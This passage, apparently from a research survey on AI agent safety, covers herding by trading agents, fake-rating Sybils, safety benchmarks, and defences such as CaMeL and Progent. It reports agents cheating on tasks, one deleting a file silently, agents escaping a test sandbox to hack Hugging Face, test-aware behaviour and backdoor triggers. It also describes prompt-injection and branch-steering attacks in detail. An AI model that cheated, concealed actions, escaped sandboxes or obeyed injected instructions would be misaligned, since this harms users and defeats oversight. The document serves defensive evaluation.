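Training worked better than the prompt. After reinforcement learning, the small Qwen model's score for market stability rose from 0.39 to 0.64. Among untrained firms competing with trained ones, 68% survived, compared with none before training. On an overall score for stability, honesty, customer welfare and profit, the trained model reached 0.79 and ranked first of 20, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.60. The comparison favours the trained model because it was trained in these same two markets. During training it competed only against fixed copies of the original model, so its performance against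 competitors that adapt is unknown.

### Correlated reactions and the Flash Crash

The standard example of trading programs making a collapse worse is the Flash Crash of May 2010, which briefly erased nearly a trillion dollars from US markets. Programs that each followed a sensible rule sold as prices fell, which pushed prices down further and triggered more sales.

Language models add another reason for agents to act alike, because many agents run on the same few models and read the same news. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain when this matters. They divide each agent's trade into a part that corrects the price, moving it towards the asset's true value, and a remainder. If the remainders of different agents are independent, they mostly cancel out. If there are *N* agents whose remainders have variance σ<sup>2</sup> and average correlation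 ρ, the variance of the average remainder is

(1 − ρ)σ<sup>2</sup>/*N* + ρσ<sup>2</sup>.

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. In a test of seven models, σ<sup>2</sup> was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Ten such agents would reduce the total to about 0.011. A hundred would leave it just above 0.010, compared with 0.0002 if they were independent.

By the same reasoning, a group of *N* agents whose errors have an average correlation of ρ is worth *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent agents. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.679 between forecasters running on the same model, so ten of them were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten answered 67.6% of questions correctly, compared with 70.2% for a single agent.

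Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders. However, their 21 pairs came from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the result is less certain than its statistics suggest.

Agents that act alike can make prices more accurate when their information is accurate. When the researchers gave agents accurate information in a simulated market, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as language models replaced random traders. They then gave every agent false commentary that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, with instructions to trade on the lower value. With only language models trading, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the level with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary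 was neutral. Because the false commentary included instructions, the test was close to indirect prompt injection on the scale of a whole market.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports a similar result from a single fake headline, which led all three models tested to sell their entire holding. The models did the same when given the hoax press release that cut the value of the company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market based on these decisions. With 400 agents, the headline caused a crash in every run, and the trading pause that US exchanges use for large stocks did not start in any of 300 headline runs.

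Even without an attacker, 400 simulated agents running on a model that sells as prices fall deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2% to 17.3%. An automatic halt and fixed loss limits, both outside the model, removed this effect and the headline crash. The size of the headline crash depends on each agent selling everything in one order and all the orders arriving within one decision cycle. Agents that sold gradually would probably do less damage.

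### Evidence from live markets

The clearest evidence from live systems concerns fake identities. ERC-8004 is a system of public registries on blockchains (shared public ledgers) where AI agents can list themselves and receive ratings. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined its records on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. More than 170,000 agents had registered, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file with a working service address.

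The ratings were even less reliable. The researchers flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as probable Sybil identities. Removing their reviews would leave 86.8% of the rated agents on Base without a valid rating. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of reviews had no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. Changing a typical agent's score enough to make it look trustworthy cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than one cent on the other two blockchains.

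The Sybil flags do not prove fraud. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts received their first money from a common source. We would expect this pattern if a single operator had created the accounts, but unrelated people can also share a source, for example by withdrawing money from the same exchange. The low cost of false ratings and the missing evidence of real transactions are firmer findings because they don't depend on guessing who owns an account.

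Agent counts can mislead in a similar way. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. Running many agents is not dishonest in itself, but anyone who took their posts for independent opinions would be badly misled.

The sums at stake in these markets are still small. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers 66 million agent payments collected across 16 blockchains over 157 days, worth $6.1 million in total, or about nine cents each on average. The researchers warn that Sybil identities can easily distort rankings based on payment volume, so these totals may overstate real trade.

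Stock trading involves more money, but there is less evidence. The broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 trading accounts run by agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. That summer the Bank of England warned that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown, and Democrats in the US House of Representatives sent the securities regulator 13 questions about correlated trading and herding, in which traders copy one another. These are concerns about what might happen, not reports of a crash caused by agents.

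In May 2026, the survey *Agentic Trading* found a lack of research on how markets are affected when many agents trade at scale. Ren and colleagues reported in November that nearly all the evidence on risks to whole markets still came from simulations, and that it conflicted. In Federal Reserve experiments, language models herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. In another study, models largely copied whatever analyst rating they were shown, even a fake one. None of the studies Ren and colleagues reviewed had applied a standard measure of herding to agents trading in a live market. The data to do so may already be available, since some public contests have models trade real money on blockchains, where anyone can verify the trades.

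## What agent-safety benchmarks test and miss

In July 2025, Yang and colleagues called safety evaluation for the agentic web "largely underexplored, with only a few preliminary efforts". The main efforts they named were SafeArena, ST-WebAgentBench and Agent-SafetyBench. This was slightly harsh even then, because their discussion of evaluation omits AgentDojo, a prompt-injection test that was already a year old. The judgement is now out of date for single agents. DECEPTICON, SusBench and MemoryDojo, which appeared later, each measure a failure that the three tests Yang and colleagues named barely cover. The judgement still largely holds for failures that spread across several services, and for markets with many agents, where nearly all the evidence comes from simulations.

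### What a useful test needs

To test whether the booking agent can safely reserve a hotel room, the task should resemble a real user's request, on a site that works like a real one. The tester also has to define the harm in advance, such as paying for a suite that nobody requested, so that a program or a judge can recognise it in the record. A control condition, the same booking without the trap, shows whether the agent can do the task at all and whether it would have bought the suite anyway. DECEPTICON used clean pages as its control.

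Usefulness and safety need separate scores. An agent that refuses every booking never makes an unwanted one, and neither does an agent that gets stuck on the first page. A safety score alone would rank both above an agent that makes 95 good bookings and five bad ones. This problem arose in WASP, where hijacked agents were not capable enough to finish the attacker's task.

### Harmful requests in SafeArena

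*SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents respond to users with bad intentions. It contains 250 harmful tasks on four simulated sites: a forum, a shop, the shop's back office and a platform for software projects. The tasks cover misinformation, harassment, illegal activity, cybercrime and social bias. Each is paired with a harmless task that requires similar skills. In one pair, the agent has to send a shop owner either a blackmail threat or a thank-you note for a discount.

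A judge model sorts each harmful run into one of four levels: immediate refusal, refusal after starting, a failed attempt, or success. The researchers also calculate a normalized safety score, which is the share of the harmless tasks the agent completed for which it did not complete the harmful twin. An agent that completes 80 harmless tasks and 20 of their harmful twins scores 1 − 20/80 = 0.75, or 75 on the paper's scale.

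This only partly removes the effect of skill, because an agent that attempts the harmful version of a task and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.2-90B scored higher than GPT-4o (34.0 versus 31.7), although it refused only 11.4% of harmful tasks and GPT-4o refused 31.4%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score, 55.0, and refused 64%. But when a person broke 49 of the tasks it had refused into innocent-looking steps, it completed all 49.

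These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The paper also gives two figures for the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed, 34.7% in the abstract and 22.8% in the conclusion. These equal 52 out of 150 and 57 out of 250, so the abstract's figure probably covers only the 150 tasks that the researchers wrote without a model's help.

SafeArena has little bearing on goal drift or context poisoning, because nobody misleads the agent. The harmful intent is also explicit in every request. Tur and colleagues leave a harder case for later work, in which a user asks an agent to delete all of one person's forum posts. The request could be reasonable if the person was harassing others, but the agent would have to read the posts to find out.

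### ST-WebAgentBench and completion under policy

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) gives agents ordinary office tasks along with rules to follow. The current version has 3,057 rules and 375 tasks in three business applications. Some rules require the user's consent before an irreversible step, and others keep the agent out of certain areas or forbid it to invent data. The rest cover security, error reporting and conflicts between instructions. Only 386 of the rules concern security, which includes resisting hostile instructions, so the benchmark mostly tests obedience.

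Its main measure is completion under policy, the share of all tasks that the agent finishes without a single violation. If *C* is 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise, *V* is the number of violations in that task, and there are *T* tasks, then

completion under policy = (number of tasks with *C* = 1 and *V* = 0)/*T*.

Suppose an agent finishes 60 of 100 tasks, but only 40 without violating a policy. Its completion rate is 60% and its completion under policy is 40%. The agent violated a policy in 20 of the 60 tasks it finished, or one third.

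A more cautious agent that finishes only 40 tasks, all without violations, also scores 40%. The measure alone therefore doesn't distinguish a careful agent from a reckless one. An agent that deletes the wrong customer record and then gets stuck also gets zero credit, the same as one that never starts. Levy and colleagues add a risk ratio, which divides the number of violations of one kind by the number of rules of that kind. If the first agent failed to ask for consent 30 times in a test with 120 consent rules, its risk ratio for consent would be 0.25. The ratio includes violations in unfinished tasks.

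In tests, three open agents, all running on GPT-4o, finished an average of 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% without violating policy. WebVoyager, the weakest agent, had the smallest gap because it seldom got far enough for the rules to matter. The agents were also unreliable. AgentWorkflowMemory finished 20% of tasks without violations in at least one of three attempts, but only 5% in all three, which is the more relevant figure for someone who relies on an agent every week.

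Completion under policy fell from 18.2% for tasks with one rule to 7.1% for tasks with five or more. Levy and colleagues conclude that agents lack robust ways to handle several constraints at once. However, a task counts as failed after a single violation, so extra rules would lower the score even if the agent followed each one equally well. For example, an agent with a 79% chance of following each rule, independent of the others, would show the same proportional fall between one rule and five, since 0.79<sup>4</sup> and 7.1/18.2 are both about 0.39.

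The consent rules test only whether the agent asks for approval. A simulated user approves every request automatically, so the rules can't show whether asking helps. Real users supervising OpenAI's Operator often failed to notice what was wrong when it stopped to ask them.

### AgentDojo and Agent-SafetyBench

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests prompt injection directly, in a simulated office suite, messaging service, travel agency and bank. It pairs each of its 97 user tasks with every attacker goal for the same service, which gives 629 test cases. In the travel service, for example, a user might want the cheapest top-rated hotel in London while the attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive one in Paris.

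The benchmark has three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share in which it achieves the attacker's goal. An agent that ignores the attacker but also abandons the user's booking does badly on the second score but not on the third. Most models in the original study lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under attack.

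AgentDojo uses fixed code to check the final state of the service, such as whether money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a judge model because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo now has over 900 combinations of tasks. The benchmark also gives agents the attacker's goals as ordinary user requests, which helps distinguish agents that resist an attack from agents that couldn't carry it out.

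AgentDojo's agents call functions, such as a hotel search, instead of clicking through pages, so the benchmark leaves out much of what only web agents face, including pop-ups and misleading buttons. Its published 2024 scores are also out of date. Models at the time solved less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best of them in less than 25% of cases.

*Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) covers a broad range of harms, with 2,000 cases in 349 simulated environments and 250 cases for each of eight kinds of harm. It also describes ten ways an agent can fail, including trusting a tool's result without checking it. In one example, a user asks for the current infection rate, one tool returns an incorrect 50%, and the agent repeats the figure without using a second tool that could have checked it. Accepting the hotel's false VIP status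 would be the same kind of failure. None of the 16 agents tested scored above 60% for safety.

This breadth makes the overall score hard to interpret. Some environments simulate technology that does not exist, such as mind cloning, and 200 cases are harmful questions that involve no tools. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) notes that only 735 of the 2,000 cases contain a request that an agent could properly fulfil. The benchmark also has no score for completing tasks, so an agent could probably improve its result by refusing more often. Several hundred cases are adapted from older tests, including AgentDojo, so good results on both this benchmark and AgentDojo are not fully independent evidence.

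### AgentFence and the software around the model

Most of these results compare models, but *Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) compares agent designs. It tested eight designs, all running on Qwen2.5-32B, against 14 classes of attack in multi-turn conversations. A run counted as broken if the record showed, for example, an unauthorised action or a corrupted goal. The average break rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT. Removing persistent memory from two designs reduced their break rates under attacks through poisoned search material or altered plans by up to 35%.

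Averages for the attack classes varied even more. Attacks that run up the user's costs had the highest rate, 62%, while prompt injection stayed below 20%. But the prompt injection figure conflicts with the paper's list of vulnerable designs. Puppala and colleagues count a design as exposed to an attack if it breaks in at least 30% of runs. They count all eight designs as exposed to direct prompt injection, so the average for that class can't be below 20%. The comparison between designs may still be sound, but the ranking of attacks is unreliable until someone resolves the conflict.

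The agents had to research short factual questions from a set of 91, answer them and support their answers with evidence. These tasks also differ greatly from shopping or booking.

### Gray Swan's tracker

The best public record for current models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm launched on 1 December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

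The cheating rate drew more attention than any other result. It is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

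| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The cheating rate measures how often an agent takes a shortcut of its own accord, not how well it resists injection, where someone else supplies the bad idea. An agent that follows instructions scrupulously might never cheat and still obey a command on a hostile page. Buyers concerned about that risk can consult Gray Swan's separate benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

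Gray Swan also pays people to attack models in public competitions. In one that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8% succeeded. The success rate was lowest against GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3%, and highest against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%. If the attempts were spread evenly over the 26 models, GPT-6.1 Terra would still have been broken more than 650 times. Only about a quarter of the participants broke any model, so the average success rate is also a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do.

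In an earlier competition with the UK government's AI Security Institute, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or about 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). The drop from 3.4% to 2.8% is not good evidence that models became safer, because the two competitions had different models and participants, and attackers have had a year and a half to improve.

### Which tests cover which threats

SafeArena is not in the table below because it tests misuse by the user, which is a separate problem. The general tests cover injection fairly well but the other threats only partly, so most of the evidence comes from specialised tests.

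| Threat | General tests | Specialised tests | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in long tasks | ST-WebAgentBench, for broken rules | Fund-manager simulation; GHOST | Simulated, often with only two possible goals |
| Page design | None of those above | DECEPTICON; TrickyArena; SusBench | Mostly short tasks; only SusBench alters live sites |
| Injection | AgentDojo; AgentFence; ST-WebAgentBench, in part | WASP | Simulated services; results depend on the attacks chosen |
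| Persistent memory | AgentFence, within one conversation | *Hidden in Memory*; MemoryDojo | Simulated histories; some tests cover each stage separately |
| Action across services | AgentDojo, where tasks combine tools | University of Washington browser tests | Simple test pages and few complete attacks |
| Many-agent markets | None of those above | Agent Bazaar; Magentic Marketplace; Vending-Bench Arena | Simulated, with few runs |

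A developer could run a booking agent through a test from every row and still not learn how failures combine. A misleading page might give the agent a false preference that leads to a bad payment at another company a month later. None of these tests covers that whole sequence, and multiplying the separate failure rates gives only a rough estimate of its likelihood, as the memory experiments showed.

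The survey by Deng and colleagues cites calls for large testbeds to study collusion and cascades. It also cites evidence that security measures can make agents worse at working together. A market test would therefore need two scores, one for the harm prevented and one for the useful trade that remains.

### Fixed attacks and changing sites

A fixed list of attacks becomes outdated. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is easy to build a defence against any specific attack, and that only an attacker who adapts to the defence can show whether it works more generally. AgentDojo therefore lets researchers add new attacks. It can also count a test case as a security failure if any attack in a collection succeeds, which is closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve.

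*Evolution Under Fire* makes Agent-SafetyBench adaptive in a similar way. It lets an attacker change one piece of text in the simulated environment but keeps the user's request, the tools and the scoring fixed, so a change in the agent's behaviour is easier to attribute to the attack. Where the attack enters may matter as much as its wording. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) runs 13 models on AgentDojo with two attack surfaces to see whether security comparisons between the models hold across both. Its title suggests that testing one surface can miss weaknesses in another.

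The opposite problem is choosing attacks because they work. PromptArmor, a security company with an interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, has a benchmark of long business tasks called *FrontierBreach*. It advertises leading attack success rates on every provider's top models. The benchmark's results may be a good guide to what a determined attacker can achieve, but a poor guide to how often an ordinary page will cause harm.

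Test cases written by language models tend to cover obvious failures and miss rare but valid ones, according to *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026). This applies to the parts of SafeArena and Agent-SafetyBench that models wrote. The paper adds that there is no principled way to evaluate how much of the range of possible failures a benchmark covers.

Most test sites also stay the same, unlike real websites. SafeArena and ST-WebAgentBench both build on WebArena, so an agent tuned to WebArena's software-project platform and shop back office may have an advantage on both. Yang and colleagues warn that safeguards that pass benchmarks often fail on unfamiliar sites. Testing on live sites would address this, but results from different months would be harder to compare because the pages might have changed.

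Live tests can also affect people who never agreed to take part. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 in which agents from another company's safety evaluation probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff. The agents did not access private data. Simulated sites avoid this risk, so they are still worth using despite their limits.

### Models that recognise or cheat on tests

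A model may behave better if it can tell that it is in a test. Menon and colleagues saw models mention that they might be in a test during the fund simulation. Keeping test items private stops a model from memorising them, but an unfamiliar shop with implausible products can still look like a test. Deng and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which someone tampers with a model so that it behaves normally in standard tests and fails only when a hidden trigger appears. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it.

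Agents can also cheat on tests. NIST, the US standards agency, describes cases in which an agent solved a task using information that the test's designers did not intend it to have. The agent then gets credit for an ability it may lack in real use. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to search records for cheating, and treats the number of cases found as a lower bound because the model can miss some.

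Cheating can also cause harm outside the test, which a score based only on correct answers would miss. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

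### Rare failures behind a good average

An average can hide a problem confined to one situation. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could mean that it cheats occasionally in many of them, or that it cheats in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. If that single scenario resembled a company's daily work, the company would have a serious problem even with the best-scoring model.

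Average scores also ignore how much each failure costs. If one booking agent makes a $20 mistake in 4% of tasks and another loses $2,000 in 0.5% of tasks, the second fails less often but loses an average of $10 per task, compared with $0.80 for the first. The second agent would still rank higher on most of the benchmarks above, because they count all failures equally.

The most damaging failures may be too rare to appear in a benchmark. If an agent makes a disastrous payment once in 1,000 tasks, a benchmark with 250 independent tasks has about a 78% chance of recording none. If a million users each gave the agent one such task, it would make about 1,000 disastrous payments.

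Serious failures may, however, be less common than the average suggests. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks on the 2024 models rarely succeeded when the attacker's goal was unusually sensitive, such as obtaining a login code. To test whether this is still true of current agents, a benchmark would need separate results for each kind of harm and enough runs involving the serious ones.

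## Defences for a single agent

Developers can protect an agent at six points between the user's request and the final action. They can train the model to ignore instructions in retrieved content, filter what it reads, keep its plan separate from untrusted data, limit its powers, check each action before it runs, or ask the user to confirm.

| Where the defence acts | What it addresses | Main cost | How it fails |
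|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Injected instructions | Repeated retraining as attacks change | Unfamiliar attacks still work |
| Filtering what it reads | Recognisable injections | False alarms | Misses text that looks like ordinary information |
| Separating plan from data | Instructions that would add or change steps | Fewer completed tasks, slower work | False data can still steer a planned step |
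| Limiting powers | Unauthorised actions, whatever their cause | Rules to write and maintain | Allows harm within the rules |
| Checking each action | Actions that don't fit the request | Delays, wrongly blocked actions | Misses harm that looks like part of the task |
| Asking the user | Costly or irreversible mistakes | The user's time and attention | People approve out of habit |

Most of this work targets prompt injection. The best-tested remedy for goal drift is still to state the goal more strongly in the prompt, although comparing the agent's actions with the original request may also detect drift.

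### Training and filtering

A developer trains a model against injection by collecting attacks that work and rewarding the model for continuing with the user's task. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a growing library of attacks from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. Anthropic adds any new attack that beats the current model to the library and uses it to inform the training of later models. OpenAI similarly released a retrained model for its Atlas browser agent after its automated attacker found a new class of injections.

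This protection barely slows or inconveniences the user. But like the instruction hierarchy, it does little against false or flattering content that contains no instructions. It is also uneven across attack routes. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks typed into the chat better than those that came through tools and outside content, which is how attacks reach a web agent.

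Filters act on content before the model uses it. The simplest ones mark outside text so that the model can tell where it came from, or repeat the user's task after it. Others delete suspected instructions. Guardrail models are separate models that look for attacks. Meta's LlamaFirewall, for example, combines a detector called Prompt Guard 2 with a model that audits the agent's reasoning. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors on AgentDojo, including Prompt Guard 2. They missed many attacks and flagged a lot of harmless content.

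OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains why better detectors may not solve prompt injection. The most effective attacks now resemble the social engineering that con artists use on people, so a filter has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. One attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 looked like a routine work email about a restructuring, and it worked in half of the tests with a particular user request. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, adds that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is still inadequate for security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

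### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test these defences on a fixed list of attacks, but the defences do much worse when the attacker can observe them and try again. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared seven defences under both conditions. The ones that did best on fixed attacks let through up to 50.0% of attacks once the attacker adapted.

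*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites even worse results from earlier work. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences in that work, although most had originally been reported to let through almost no attacks. Their success rate was 96% against Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection. In Shi and colleagues' tests with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, a version of the same model let through only 4.8%.

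These are close to worst cases, because the attackers could make many attempts and learn from each one, but someone who posts a hostile hotel review may never find out whether an agent obeyed it. According to the same paper, such defences are still useful as one layer among several.

Ordinary code has worked better as a defence where it can detect the harm. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 adaptive attacks against nine configurations to try to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A program that checked each reply before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. But a program can search for a known secret much more easily than it can detect that a hotel is bad.

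*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (November 2026) reports that adaptive tests of defences for web agents are still limited. Its benchmark lets the attacker change a pop-up and the look of pages the attacker controls, and refines the attacks separately for each defence. For defences that raise alarms, an attack counts as successful only if the harmful action comes before the first alarm.

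### How CaMeL separates plans from data

Training and filtering both leave the model to decide which instructions to follow. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), finalises the agent's plan before any model reads untrusted text. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to pair a privileged model, which can use tools but never reads untrusted text, with a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools.

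Willison explains the system with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, with steps to fetch the last email, extract Bob's address and send the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email without showing it to the privileged model.
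3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter applies a policy, such as allowing emails only to trusted recipients. If the address is unknown, it can ask the user to approve the message.

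If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, the instruction fails because the program has no step for forwarding anything and the quarantined model can't add one. The hidden text might instead lead the quarantined model to return an attacker's address. Willison's original design had no protection against this, because the plan would run as written and send the reminder to the wrong person. In CaMeL, the policy catches it, because the tag shows that the address came from an email.

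The protection is weaker when the false data doesn't trigger a policy. If a hotel page gives a false guest rating, the quarantined model may return it as a valid number, and the program will compare it with the other ratings as planned.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL stops nearly all injections in tests, but estimates of how much it reduces task completion vary. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival system, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. On the benchmark's banking tasks, *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found that CaMeL completed 37.5% with its policies switched on. With the policies off, it completed about twice as many, but some injections succeeded.

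In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) describe the performance loss in CaMeL's earlier evaluations as comparatively modest. Differences between the models tested may explain part of the disagreement, since stronger models lost less performance with the paper's own extended version of CaMeL. SecureClaw's adaptation may also have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

Some tasks don't suit the design, whichever model it uses. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list from an email, the privileged model can't plan the steps because it isn't allowed to read the list. The user also has to maintain the policies and answer questions about unknown recipients.

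The guarantee can fail when agents work together, even if each one uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent read a database, a second summarised the results and a third sent messages. The first two treated an instruction hidden in the database as untrusted data. But the second put the summary into its request to the third, which read the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed job applicants' details to an outsider.

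In a larger test, attacks on teams of agents succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent used it separately. The rate fell to 0.0% when the agents sent instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. A booking agent that hands its hotel search to another company's agent would need similar separate channels.

### CaMeL in a browser

Each tool in AgentDojo does one thing, such as sending an email. A browser agent instead clicks points on a screen, and the same click might confirm a booking or cancel it, depending on the page. A planner that can't see the screen also has to prepare for every page that might appear.

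In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write all the branches in advance. For example, the plan closes a cookie banner if there is one, then checks whether the right page is open. These plans averaged 213 lines of code and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls on AgentDojo.

The researchers report that the system retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance, but this figure is generous because it counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. By that measure, the protected system solved 62 of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. On a single attempt, it solved 31, or 28%.

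An attacker can't add steps to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their tests, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner, and the agent clicked it because closing cookie banners was part of the plan. Extra checks on the model's reading of the page did not reliably prevent this.

*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) reports another weakness in the same system. Even when the plan is sound, hostile content can mislead the model that locates a button on the screen. In the paper's test, an agent that was supposed to upvote one forum post downvoted a different one in four of five runs.

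Secure-CUA plans one action at a time and covers the untrusted parts of each page, such as reviews and advertisements, with labelled blanks. From this masked page, the planner writes a small program for the next action. The program fixes in advance what to ask about the hidden text and how the answers may be used. An isolated model answers the questions, and another model finds the right button on the masked page. If the task is to copy a customer review into a product description, the review determines what the agent types but not where.

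Across 400 WebArena tasks and three models, Secure-CUA completed 53.55%, compared with 55.12% for an undefended agent and 13.17% for Foerster and colleagues' system. It took about three times as long as the undefended agent and used 10.3% more tokens. Its effect on task completion varied widely. On one site, Gemini 3.8 Flash did 20.4 percentage points better with the defence, while Claude Opus 5 did up to 13.4 points worse in another setting.

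Choudhary and colleagues ran these tests without an attacker. Their case for security rests on a proof that assumes the system has labelled all hostile content as untrusted. The labelling rules, which they wrote by hand, treat everything from the site's own developer as trusted. This is reasonable protection against a hostile review, but not against a dark pattern such as a shop's preselected insurance or a hotel's false VIP notice, which would count as trusted content.

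### Progent and least privilege

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access and powers that its current task needs. These limits block a forbidden action whatever its cause, so they cover the agent's own mistakes as well as injections and false memories. The Frontier Model Forum describes a simple version for preventing data theft. Such theft requires an agent with private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with outsiders. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft but may make the agent much less useful.

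Shi and colleagues' Progent applies least privilege to individual tool calls. Each rule allows or forbids a tool and can set conditions on how the agent uses it. For example, a rule might allow a booking function only for a particular hotel and a price of up to $300. Ordinary code compares every call with the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows. It then tells the agent why, so the agent can try another way to complete the task.

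Writing rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model drafts them from the user's request before the agent reads any outside content. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

which means that it allows nothing new. Any other change needs approval, even if it removes ten permissions and adds one. An SMT solver, a program that checks logical statements, makes the comparison, so persuasive text on a page can't affect the result.

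This lets Progent handle the to-do list that CaMeL can't. In the paper's example, the agent can at first only search for a particular email from Alice. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be sent to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes letting the agent read those messages and post to Slack. This needs approval because it expands the agent's permissions. If one of the messages contained a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, permission to send email would need approval too, and the person or program that approves requests would have to distinguish that malicious request from the legitimate one.

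On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. The tests simulated a careless user who approved every request for new powers. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval. The first set of rules alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%, and careful human review reduced it to zero.

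SecureClaw's comparison was less favourable to Progent, which let through at least 20 of the 629 attacks (more than 3%) but completed twice as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, and that hostile content may lead the system to loosen them. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved hostile tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Progent also can't control clicks on a screen, which excludes much of what web agents do. It works best where a site offers a structured connection.

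### A purchase with three limits

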